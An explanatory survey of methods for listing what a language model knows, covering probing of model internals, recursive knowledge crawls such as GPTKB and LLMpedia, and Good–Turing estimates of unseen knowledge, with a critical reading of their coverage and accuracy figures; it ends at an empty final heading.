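# Listing what a language model knows: reading its internals versus sampling its answers

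## What it means to list a model's knowledge

A language model is a program that continues text, and it takes in a great deal of information about the world as it learns to do so. A knowledge inventory is a list meant to contain everything a model knows, either overall or within one domain. Researchers make these lists either by sampling, which means prompting the model and collecting its answers, or by reading its internals, which means extracting information from the numbers inside it.

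Ordinary knowledge tests only score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, point out that such tests reveal only knowledge on topics the tester already had in mind. When they let GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, list facts more freely, it produced a good deal about art periods and people's hobbies, which existing databases of facts do not cover. This limitation matters more when the knowledge is dangerous, because testers cannot write questions about hazards they have not thought of.

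### How a model finishes a sentence

A model given the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" first splits it into tokens, the words and word fragments in its fixed vocabulary. The words in this sentence are common, so each is normally one token. Rarer names are split into several tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

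For each token the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. A layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network) works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its own output to it:

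vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because one layer can pass information to a later layer only by adding it there.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector at the final token, "of", by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. If the model has learned the fact, "basketball" gets the highest score.

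The matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The vectors are activations, which the model computes anew each time. The prompt doesn't contain the word "basketball", so the link between Jordan and his sport must come from the weights and appear in the activations at some point during the run.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) traces where a recalled attribute appears inside GPT-2 and a larger open model, GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each. According to the paper, early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("plays the sport of") then moves to the final token, and attention in the upper layers copies the matching attribute there. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the vector at "Jordan"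 can encode basketball without any information from the later word "sport". Blocking the final token's attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

The account is still influential, but the study covered only prompts that the models completed correctly, so it explains how recall succeeds much better than why it fails. Even among those prompts, the last step, in which attention extracts the answer, appeared in about 70%.

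### Four meanings of "the model knows"

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defining Knowledge* that researchers use the word "knowledge" rather loosely when describing language models, and they use five definitions from philosophy to make it more precise. Some of these definitions require justification, and others require coherent beliefs. An inventory of a model's knowledge can probably use a less demanding definition, but it needs to distinguish four claims, because a method that establishes one often doesn't settle the others.

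A fact is *encoded* when the weights contain it, whether or not the model can produce it when asked. Researchers cannot look a fact up directly in the weights, so they need a test. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the model a passage from Wikipedia that breaks off just before the answer, and ask it either to complete the statement or to answer a question about it. They sample eight responses to each task. If more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right, they count the fact as encoded, on the reasoning that a model must have stored a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like its training data. Because the test infers storage from outputs alone, it can be used on closed models, but a model that fails it may still have the fact.

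*Recall* means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as recalled only if the model correctly answers four questions about it, two in each direction. Direction matters because a model may correctly answer that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band first played there. Wording can matter too. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Whether that model can recall the capital depends on how many wordings the tester requires it to answer correctly. A fact can also remain encoded after the model stops recalling it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), facts that a model had stopped producing after further training kept about 69% of their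 original gain in log-probability.

Information is *active* when the model's activations carry it during a particular run. For example, Geva and colleagues took GPT-J's vector at the end of the name Joe Montana, partway through the stack, and multiplied it by the unembedding matrix. The words that scored highly included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Active information may never reach the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect. The words "halfway" and "done" appeared in its activations but not in the prompt or the answer.

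Finally, the model may *output* the fact. This is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees, and it is weak evidence about the other three. A model can recall a fact without outputting it, because nobody asked or because it was trained to withhold the answer. It can also output a correct answer that it never stored, by guessing or by working it out from other facts. Information can also be active without being stored in the weights. For example, a prompt that states the time of a meeting puts that time into the activations for the length of the run.

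### Where to look

Researchers can look for a model's knowledge in its outputs, activations and weights. Anyone who can send the model a prompt can see its outputs. Those outputs depend on the prompts, and better prompts might have drawn out more, so Hu and colleagues regard any list made this way as a lower bound on what the model knows.

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, but it can reveal information that the model's answer leaves out. It still requires an input. Someone who never feeds the model a sentence about Michael Jordan will not find information about basketball in the activations at the token "Jordan", so the choice of texts limits what a reading of activations can find, much as the choice of questions limits a test.

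The weights are the only part of a model's internals that can be read without choosing an input text. In the simplest case, Elhage and colleagues multiply the embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector of every token, by the unembedding matrix. The product is a table that scores every token as a successor to every other token. For example, "Obama" scores high after "Barack". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion cells, very few of which anyone would call facts. Elhage and colleagues also extracted richer tables from models with a single attention layer, but those models had no MLP layers, where Geva and colleagues locate most of the loading of attributes.

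An "encoded fact" may also have no single location in the weights. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different parameters when the model uses it for different tasks. If that holds generally, someone reading the weights cannot expect to find each fact only once.

### What an entry can be

Methods also differ in what they put on the list. The smallest kind of entry is a token, which is easy to produce but hard to interpret. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's activations favour "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", as well as "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The list doesn't show how Sukarno and Bangkok are related, so a reader cannot tell whether the model encodes a false claim about him or only loosely associates South-East Asian places with one another. Tokens can also be fragments, such as "Wash" for "Washington", and many ideas have no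 single token.

A concept, such as "royalty", is a broader entry that many different words can express. Researchers usually look for a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and a vector carries the concept to the extent that it points that way. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress many features into a few dimensions, for instance 20 features into five. When each feature was rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions by giving them directions that were only nearly perpendicular, which caused some interference between features. If large models do the same, the number of dimensions in a vector does not reveal how many concepts it can carry, which would complicate the plan to make models safe by checking every feature.

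A fact triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics). Unlike a token or a concept, it makes a claim that can be true or false. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models hold but do not express, uses triples because their fixed structure makes them simpler to evaluate. That structure can leave out necessary context, such as a date. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) points out that "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no unique completion without one, since the answer is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. A list can also repeat a fact under different names. The list that Hu and colleagues drew from GPT-4o-mini has separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and "Elbe", some giving the river's length as 1,094 km and others as 1,091 km. The number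 of facts in a list therefore depends on whether such entries are counted together or separately.

Knowing a procedure means knowing how to do something, which philosophers since Gilbert Ryle have distinguished from knowing that something is true. This kind of knowledge is hard to express as triples. A list could contain every ingredient and temperature in a chemical synthesis without showing whether the model can put the steps in order or help someone when a step goes wrong. This is a serious gap for dangerous knowledge, because the harm often comes from having a working procedure.

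### Coverage and false positives

Suppose that a model knows 1,000 facts in some domain and that a method lists 600 items. The model does know 450 of them. The method's coverage, the share of the model's knowledge that it lists, is then 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. The other 150 items are false positives, so a quarter of the list is false. With K for the set of facts the model knows and L for the list:

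coverage = |L ∩ K| / |K| = 450 / 1,000

false share of the list = |L \ K| / |L| = 150 / 600

It takes both figures to judge a method. One that printed the entire vocabulary would reach full coverage of token entries and be useless.

Database researchers use a ratio similar to the first one. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) divide the number of statements in a database by the number in an ideal database that contains every true statement about the domain. They call the result recall and note that other authors use "completeness" or "coverage" with little consistency. Their formula assumes that the database contains no errors, so applying it directly to the example would give 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, which is 15 points too high.

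Coverage also depends on what counts as knowing, so a coverage figure means little unless its author says which sense of "know" it uses. Suppose the 1,000 facts are those the model encodes, and it can recall only 700 of them, including all 450 on the list. The list then covers 45% of what the model encodes and 64% of what it can recall.

Here, a false positive is a listed item that the model doesn't actually believe, whether or not the item is true. Hu and colleagues note that their "knowledge base" could equally be called a "belief base". It gives the number of children of the engineer Vannevar Bush and is off by one. If GPT-4o-mini consistently holds that wrong number, the item belongs in an inventory of its knowledge. Other items look more like inventions, such as the run of fictional characters that includes "Agent 71" and "Agent 72". A web search can show that a claim is untrue, but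 it can't distinguish a mistaken belief from an improvised answer, which would be a false positive.

Even so, false positives are easier to estimate than coverage, because they are on the list. A researcher can draw a hundred listed items at random, test the model on each, and use the share it fails as an estimate for the whole list. Estimating coverage also requires the figure of 1,000, which is normally unknown. Training leaves no record of which facts the model learned, and facts missing from the list can't be sampled from it.

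In some domains, the total number of items can be known. The survey by Razniewski and colleagues gives the example of the Nobel Prize in Physics, which had 218 winners at the time, so a tester could question a model about each of them. But this works only where someone already has the complete list, which is where an inventory is least needed. Many subjects have no natural total. Einstein played the violin, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should also count among his hobbies. A large reference work can't supply the missing total either. Roughly two thirds of the subjects that GPT-4o-mini listed have no entry in Wikidata, the volunteer-built database of facts. The model made some of those up, but many are real. Researchers can get around the problem by planting a known piece of information in a model and checking whether a method finds it. For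 everything else a model has learned, a coverage figure depends on an estimate of how much the list has missed.

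## Building an inventory by asking: fixed questions and recursive crawls

The simplest way to find out what a language model knows is to ask it a prepared list of questions. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues published a question set called LAMA, which turns known facts into sentences with a blank, such as "DirectX is developed by ___". A model gets credit for a fact if it ranks the right word first. One part of LAMA covers 41 relations, with up to 1,000 facts from Wikidata for each, and uses one handwritten sentence template for each relation.

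The results depend heavily on that sentence. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched Wikipedia for other wordings and made more by translating prompts into German and back. BERT, an early Google model, filled the blank about DirectX with "Intel" but correctly put "Microsoft" before "released the DirectX". Across the 41 relations, the handwritten sentences drew out 31.1% of the facts from the smaller version of BERT, and a weighted combination of many wordings drew out 39.6%. In a prompt about athletes' positions, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy by 23 points. The model's weights were the same throughout, so Jiang and colleagues treat any such score as a lower bound on what the model knows.

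However, part of BERT's 31.1% score may come from favoring common answers rather than from knowledge of the particular people. For some relations one answer dominates (French is the answer to more than half of the native-language questions), and a program that always gave each relation's most common answer would score 22.0%.

Rewording questions can't reveal facts that nobody asks about. Hu and colleagues call this flaw "availability bias", a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Asking a model to summarize its own knowledge doesn't help much either. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, and it replied that it didn't "know" any. The list they were auditing, drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, contains about 1.2 million people.

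### How a crawl works

That list came from a crawl, in which each answer supplies the subjects of the next questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues tried this in 2023 and got fewer than 100 facts from each starting point. Hu and colleagues then extended the method to millions of subjects and named the list GPTKB.

The crawl of GPT-4o-mini starts from one seed entity, Vannevar Bush. The choice hardly matters, because the crawl reaches MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The prompt is a request for everything the model knows about a subject, written as fact triples, or an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. It includes a suggested number of triples: 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects, and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. Without this guidance, the number varied too little between famous and obscure subjects. But the suggested numbers seem to have skewed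 the counts, since about 860,000 subjects have 10 triples and 66,000 have 50. The length of an entry is therefore a poor guide to how much the model knows about its subject.

The next step is to find new subjects among the objects of the triples. Many objects are dates, numbers or descriptive phrases, and early versions of the crawl ended up in translations and vocabulary, so Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the named entities, such as people, places, organisations and films. New ones join a queue, which the crawl processes breadth-first, finishing every subject one step from the seed before starting on those two steps away.

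Duplicates are merged after the questioning. GPT-4o-mini had used 788,000 different names for relations, including "instanceOf" and "isA". A program merged rarer names into more common ones with similar meanings, which left 567,000. Duplicate subjects are harder to merge. Hu and colleagues merged only people, and only when two entries had the same birth date, similar names and at least 30% of their triples in common, so duplicate entries for rivers such as the Elbe remained.

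A crawl can run until its queue is empty, but Hu and colleagues stopped this one ten steps from the seed, after 27 hours and $3,500 in fees, including trial runs. By then they had asked about 5.8 million subjects and received non-empty answers for 2.9 million of them, which yielded 101 million triples.

### How accurate the large crawls are

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available that summer, and again stopped at ten steps. To check each list, they had Llama 3.1 70B compare about 1,000 randomly chosen triples with web search snippets.

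| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million |
| Subjects | 2.9 million | 6.1 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,136 |
| Subjects confirmed by web search | 74% | 85.3% |
| Triples judged true | 31% | 75.5% |
| Triples judged plausible | 61% | 5.0% |
| Triples judged implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% |

The last row isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 makes more mistakes, because the two checks used different labels and the checker put most of GPT-4o-mini's triples under "plausible". In a manual check of 100 triples from GPT-4.1, 75% were correct and 14% were wrong. The rest were undecidable, mostly because part of the triple made no sense. In a direct comparison on about 20,000 subjects each, web searches confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o-mini and 78% of those from the larger GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues wanted to crawl GPT-4o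 in full, but estimated that it would cost $825,000.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used exam, and conclude that such benchmarks overstate the model's accuracy. The comparison is a bit unfair, because MMLU is multiple-choice and shows the model the right answer among the options. More surprisingly, they found that accuracy stayed roughly level as the crawl moved away from the seed, even though fewer and fewer subjects had a Wikidata entry.

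They also sorted 50 triples they could not confirm. In 32, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. Nine had subjects that were obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The other nine had a dubious relation, probably because the merging step had gone wrong. One of these lists a "method" for the television series *Connections*, but the value is the series' identification number in the film database IMDb. GPT-4.1 presumably never produced that triple, so the clean-up seems to have added a false positive.

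A crawl can leave out many facts, even ones that follow from those it records. Marriage is symmetric, but only 16% of the spouse triples from GPT-4.1 have a matching triple in the other direction. When Ghosh and colleagues prompted the model for 100 of the missing triples, it gave the right spouse 9% of the time, returned nothing 13% of the time and made up an answer in the remaining cases, so filling the gaps this way would have added far more false triples than true ones.

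The GPT-4.1 list also leans heavily towards people and culture. In a random sample of 1,000 entities, 60% were classed under the humanities and 23.8% under the arts, compared with 0.2% under science and none under health or mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign of a serious gap in the model's knowledge. I think the crawl's rules are a more likely explanation.

The prompt has the model return nothing for a subject that is not a named entity, so a type of reaction or a laboratory technique never gets its own entry. A model that does well on academic exams clearly knows some mathematics.

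The list contains almost no private data either, only phone numbers for two subjects and an email address for one. Ghosh and colleagues describe the model's knowledge as well filtered, but say their analysis does not guarantee privacy. Asking for general facts about someone is a weak test of whether the model could produce that person's address.

### Whether a crawl ends

Both large crawls stopped at a fixed depth, so they could not show whether a crawl ever finishes. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, a German share index. They crawled each topic ten times with GPT-4.1-mini, and all 30 runs finished. Babylon took about three hours and produced about 1,670 named entities per run, compared with 274 for the DAX and 163 for the sitcom. Starting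 the Babylon crawl from ten different seeds made almost no difference to its size.

Changing the language made a large difference. The researchers stopped the Babylon crawls in Italian, German and French after 96 hours, while they were still running. Among the crawls that finished, the Turkish one produced 412 entities and the Russian one 6,016, so it is hard to tell from any one run how much GPT-4.1-mini knows about Babylon.

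The choice of model also affected how long the crawl ran and how many entities it listed. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, finished in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Teuken 7B had not finished after 96 hours. By then, Llama 4 Scout had listed about 440,000 entities, over 250 times as many as GPT-4.1-mini.

The Italian crawl kept producing slight variations on names it already had. For example, "the government of Elam" led to "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout listed Wikidata-style identification numbers, many of them made up, and drifted as far as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. Teuken repeated a syllable, producing "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and each extra "mu" counted as a new entity. The queue shrinks only while each subject adds fewer than one new name on average, which may never happen if a model generates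 claims about every altered name.

Giordano and Razniewski suggest that their results can help researchers decide when to stop a general crawl. They expect a topic to be complete once the crawl has gone 20 steps beyond first reaching it, because the Babylon runs went about 20 steps deep. By that rule, the two large crawls, which went only ten steps from the seed, can't be relied on to have finished any topic. Some narrow topics need fewer steps. The DAX runs, for example, took about eight.

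### Whether a crawl repeats

A crawl that ends has run out of new names, but another run may still find different ones. Giordano and Razniewski compared pairs of runs by dividing the number of names in both lists by the number of distinct names in either. The average was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the DAX. For two lists of equal length, 0.33 means that about half of the names on each list also appear on the other:

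shared part of each list = 2 × 0.33 / (1 + 0.33) ≈ 0.50

These differences arose even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is consistent but variably expressed, although their own figures suggest that wording explains only a small part of the variation. Across the two Babylon runs, 50% of names had an exact match in the other run, and also counting names with nearly identical meanings raised this only to 58%. Of the 1,060 names found only in the first run, just 152 had a close equivalent in the second.

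Many of the missing names never entered the queue because the model hadn't mentioned the entities that lead to them. If the model doesn't mention a king in one run, the crawl may never ask about the people and places connected with him. In other cases the model mentioned something but didn't classify it as a named entity. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, had seven triples in the first run and the same seven in the fifth, but none in the other eight. Names absent from Wikidata were the least likely to recur, possibly because the model recalls them unreliably or made them up.

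Even repeating a single question gives unstable results. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 of the answers contained about 21 triples each, and another 32 averaged 38. Together, the 52 shorter answers contained 79 different triples, some of them paraphrases, so each answer held only about a quarter of the total.

Keeping only what recurs across runs makes the list more stable but reduces its coverage. Across three Babylon runs, between 564 and 689 entities appeared in every run, well under half the number in a typical single run. For their final lists, Giordano and Razniewski kept triples that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. They didn't check whether any of the triples were true, so it is unclear how many errors this removes. Overlap between runs can also help estimate how much all of them missed.

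### Articles instead of triples

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) collects encyclopedia articles instead of triples. The model proposes section headings for a subject, then writes the article and marks other subjects as links. The crawl removes duplicates and generic terms such as "engineer" from these links and adds the rest to its queue. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote about a million articles this way, and Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller runs on particular topics brought the total to about 1.3 million.

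To measure accuracy, Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of gpt-5-mini's subjects at random and found Wikipedia articles for 567 of them. A second model split each generated article into as many as ten claims and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. The other 30.5% were unverifiable, meaning the article neither supported nor contradicted them.

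*LLMPEDIA*, the project's September 2026 paper (Saeed and Razniewski), calls the model's dominant failure "silence, not error". "Silence" here refers to the evidence, which had nothing on the claims the model wrote. In the paper's example, an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims and left six undecided, but a wider set of websites supported five of those six.

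This example makes the undecided claims look like real knowledge that Wikipedia omits. Saeed and Razniewski lean towards that reading for subjects far from the seed. Between one step and six steps away, the share of supported claims fell from 94% to 56%, while the share of contradicted claims never rose above 2%. They argue that support falls because the evidence doesn't cover what the model knows, not because the model asserts more falsehoods. But sources will rarely contradict an invented detail about an obscure person, so one would expect few contradictions whether the claims were true or invented. The September paper's abstract states more cautiously that the evidence cannot distinguish rare knowledge from plausible invention.

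The subjects outside Wikipedia are even harder to check. Of the 433 in the sample, 122 had no usable evidence on the approved websites, so the accuracy figures leave them out. For the remaining 311, the websites supported 57.6% of the claims and contradicted 0.6%. The excluded subjects may be real but poorly documented, or they may not exist.

Saeed and Razniewski also compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models. Only 7.3% of the distinct subjects appeared in all three lists, making up about 17% of each list. They take this as evidence that the models know different things, but all three crawls stopped with subjects still in the queue, so two models with the same knowledge could have covered different parts of it in their first 120,000 articles. The Babylon study is a better comparison because it includes crawls that ran to the end. In that study, runs by the three models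 that finished overlapped by 0.27 on average, not far below the 0.33 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1-mini alone.

### Guesses on the list

Checking entries against the web can't separate a model's beliefs from its guesses, and even a true entry may be a lucky guess. Lucky guesses are most likely when one answer is common or when the answer can be inferred from a name.

How often a model guesses varies enormously. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and it allows models to decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions that a model did not get right:

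hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates, at 4% and 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released later that month, had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting. It was also second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), so a model can evidently know a lot and still guess often.

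The effect on a list would be large. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 59% and the other 4%. The first gives about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of its 84 answers are wrong. The second gives about two, or 3% of its 62 answers. These rates are a rough guide to false positives, because some wrong answers are mistaken beliefs and some right ones are guesses. A crawl also uses a different prompt, and a model might be more or less likely to return an empty list than to decline a question.

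Guessing probably also affects whether a crawl ends, since the queue empties only if the model answers that it doesn't know some subjects. Giordano and Razniewski suspect this but didn't test it. Hu and colleagues suggest more cautious prompts, or dropping entries in which the model reports low confidence. Saeed and Razniewski had gpt-5-mini rate its confidence in each linked subject and discarded those below 0.75, but accuracy barely changed. Having the model write a fact sheet before each article worked better, cutting unverifiable claims from 6.0% to 3.4% in a test on 500 articles, but it raised the cost by about a third.

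Asking the same question many times can expose improvised answers that change from run to run, but not guesses that follow a rule. For example, a model that assumes everyone with a French name speaks French will give the same answer every time. Repetition can also fail to find facts that a crawl missed, since some facts a model holds do not appear even in 1,000 sampled answers.

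## Estimating how much has not been listed

A method that ecologists use to count the fish in a lake can turn the overlap between two crawls into a rough total. They catch and mark N fish, put them back, and later catch K more, of which L turn out to have a mark. If every fish is equally easy to catch, the lake holds about N × K / L fish. The Babylon crawls by Giordano and Razniewski listed about 1,670 names each, and two runs shared about half of them:

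total ≈ 1,670 × 1,670 / 835 = 3,340

The true total is probably higher than the estimate, because a model is far more likely to list some names than others. Two runs will both list a famous king, which makes the overlap larger than if all names were equally likely. The estimate also includes any names the model makes up.

### Items seen once or twice

A better method uses the number of times each item appears. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, reporting on wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted later used the same approach to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never used in his surviving works.

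Suppose a sample of 1,000 observations contains 200 items seen once and 80 seen twice. The chance that the next observation is new is then about 200/1,000, or 20%. This is because an observation taken out of the sample would be new to the remaining 999 only if its item appeared once, which is true of 200 of the 1,000 observations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a worst-case error bound for this estimate, which is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 observations at 95% confidence. The actual error will usually be much smaller.

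Predicting how many new items will turn up takes more work. Say that an item appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, and that its appearances are random and independent. The probability that it is missing from the first sample but appears in a further sample t times as large is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λt)) = e^(−λ) × (λt − (λt)²/2! + (λt)³/3! − …)

The probability that it appears exactly s times in the first sample is e^(−λ) × λ^s / s!, so each term on the right is t^s times one of these probabilities. Adding up over all items gives an estimate that uses only the observed counts, where n₁ is the number of items seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on:

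new items ≈ t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

This works well when the further sample is no larger than the first. Beyond t = 1 the powers of t grow quickly, and small accidents in the counts can swing the result enormously. The smoothed Good–Turing estimator therefore shrinks the later terms and stops after the first k:

new items ≈ h₁·n₁ + h₂·n₂ + … + h_k·n_k

h_s = −(−t)^s × P(at least s heads in k tosses)

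Here the coin lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). With k = 2 and t = 1, it is a fair coin tossed twice. The chance of at least one head is 0.75 and the chance of two is 0.25, so the weights are 0.75 and −0.25:

new items ≈ 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 80 = 130

So another 1,000 observations should yield about 130 new items. This is fewer than 200 because the chance of finding a new item falls as the list grows.

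### Counting theorems and diseases

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply the formula to language models in a procedure called KnowSum. For theorems, they sent each of nine models the same prompt thousands of times, asking for 20 theorem names and encouraging rare ones. They looked up each name on Wikipedia, on ProofWiki and in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, and discarded any they couldn't find. They then merged different names for the same theorem, counted how often each theorem appeared, and estimated how many new ones would appear in a further set of queries 100 times as large. For diseases, they asked for 50 names at a time and checked them against the Disease Ontology, a medical catalogue.

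The first column below is a rough count of valid answers to the mathematics prompt, including laws and lemmas as well as theorems. Each figure is the number of times the model gave its most common answer, divided by that answer's published share of the total.

| Model | Valid answers | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 540,000 | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
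| GPT-3.5 | 540,000 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 490,000 | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 430,000 | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 17,000 | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95,000 | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92,000 | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 570,000 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 460,000 | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

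Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of what they know. They also point out that GPT-4o overtakes the older GPT-3.5 once the count includes unseen theorems, as one would expect. But other estimates are hard to believe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is estimated to know 201 theorems, while a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters is estimated to know 1,331.

Claude seems to have received fewer queries. Li and colleagues report 30,000 theorem queries for every model, but Claude's most common theorem appeared 5,008 times and the next three 4,994 times each, which suggests it answered about 5,000 queries. The disease counts similarly suggest about 1,090 queries instead of 3,000.

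However, this can't be the main explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 evidently answered all 30,000 theorem queries and still produced only 148 distinct theorems. It gave almost the same list every time. Even its eighth most common theorem appeared about 27,000 times, compared with about 9,000 times for the eighth most common theorem from the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Mistral 7B produced five times as many distinct theorems as DeepSeek-V3 from a small fraction of the valid answers.

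It seems much more likely that the estimate mainly measures how varied a model's answers are under one prompt. Li and colleagues also use the same estimator to measure variety. When they asked the models to invent a dream job, the small Llama produced 770 distinct answers, DeepSeek-V3 seven and Gemini three. They attribute the low numbers to "more deterministic generation behavior", and the same explanation would fit the theorem counts. Raising the temperature, which makes outputs more random but leaves the model's weights unchanged, also raised the estimated number of theorems.

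Tests that ask about particular facts rank models very differently. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked 93 open models 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Llama 3 3B would be an extraordinary exception to this trend if it really knew five times as many theorems as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.

### How far the formula can stretch

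KnowSum also extrapolates very far. Li and colleagues tested it by hiding part of their data and predicting what that part contained. The predictions were accurate, but the hidden part was never more than three times the size of the rest, whereas the published totals use t = 100. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) notes that theory supports the smoothed estimator only for t up to roughly the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 13 for 600,000 observations.

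At t = 100 and k = 8, the setting used for most of the models, the first four weights are about 7.7, −26.4, 52.4 and −65.2. If a single theorem had appeared three times instead of four, the estimated total would rise by about 118, which is more than the formula's entire estimate of 81 unseen theorems for Claude.

Some of the estimated totals are impossible because they are larger for part of a category than for the whole. For Mistral 7B, the estimate is 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of any kind. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 241 theorems but only 203 theorems, laws, lemmas and other named results combined.

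Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because the estimates level off at around t = 80. The formula levels off whatever the data, so this does not show that the models are running out of theorems by then. In the worked example with k = 2, the prediction approaches 2 × 200 − 80 = 320 as t increases and never exceeds it.

Checking can also let wrong answers through. Mistral's most common "valid" answers include "List of Theorems", which appeared 574 times and presumably passed because Wikipedia has a page with that title.

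*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), a study of how much training text models reproduce word for word, provides a better long-range test. The researchers generated a billion tokens with GPT-J and found about 590,000 distinct 50-token passages copied from its training data. A Good–Turing extrapolation estimated the total at 3.6 million. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found over 30 million, so the estimate was at least eight times too low. The extrapolation improved with more data, but a small sample could rank models in the wrong order. Pythia-1.4B, a smaller open model, at first produced more copied passages than GPT-J and later fell behind.

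In one comparison, GPT-J could complete 5,010 passages when given their openings, but only 1,799 of them had appeared in several hundred billion tokens of sampled text. An estimate of unseen items covers only what the same sampling would eventually produce, so it may leave out the other passages, which might hardly ever appear that way. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) say in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* that their estimates of undiscovered prompt wordings likewise apply only to the sampling methods they used.

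### What silence proves

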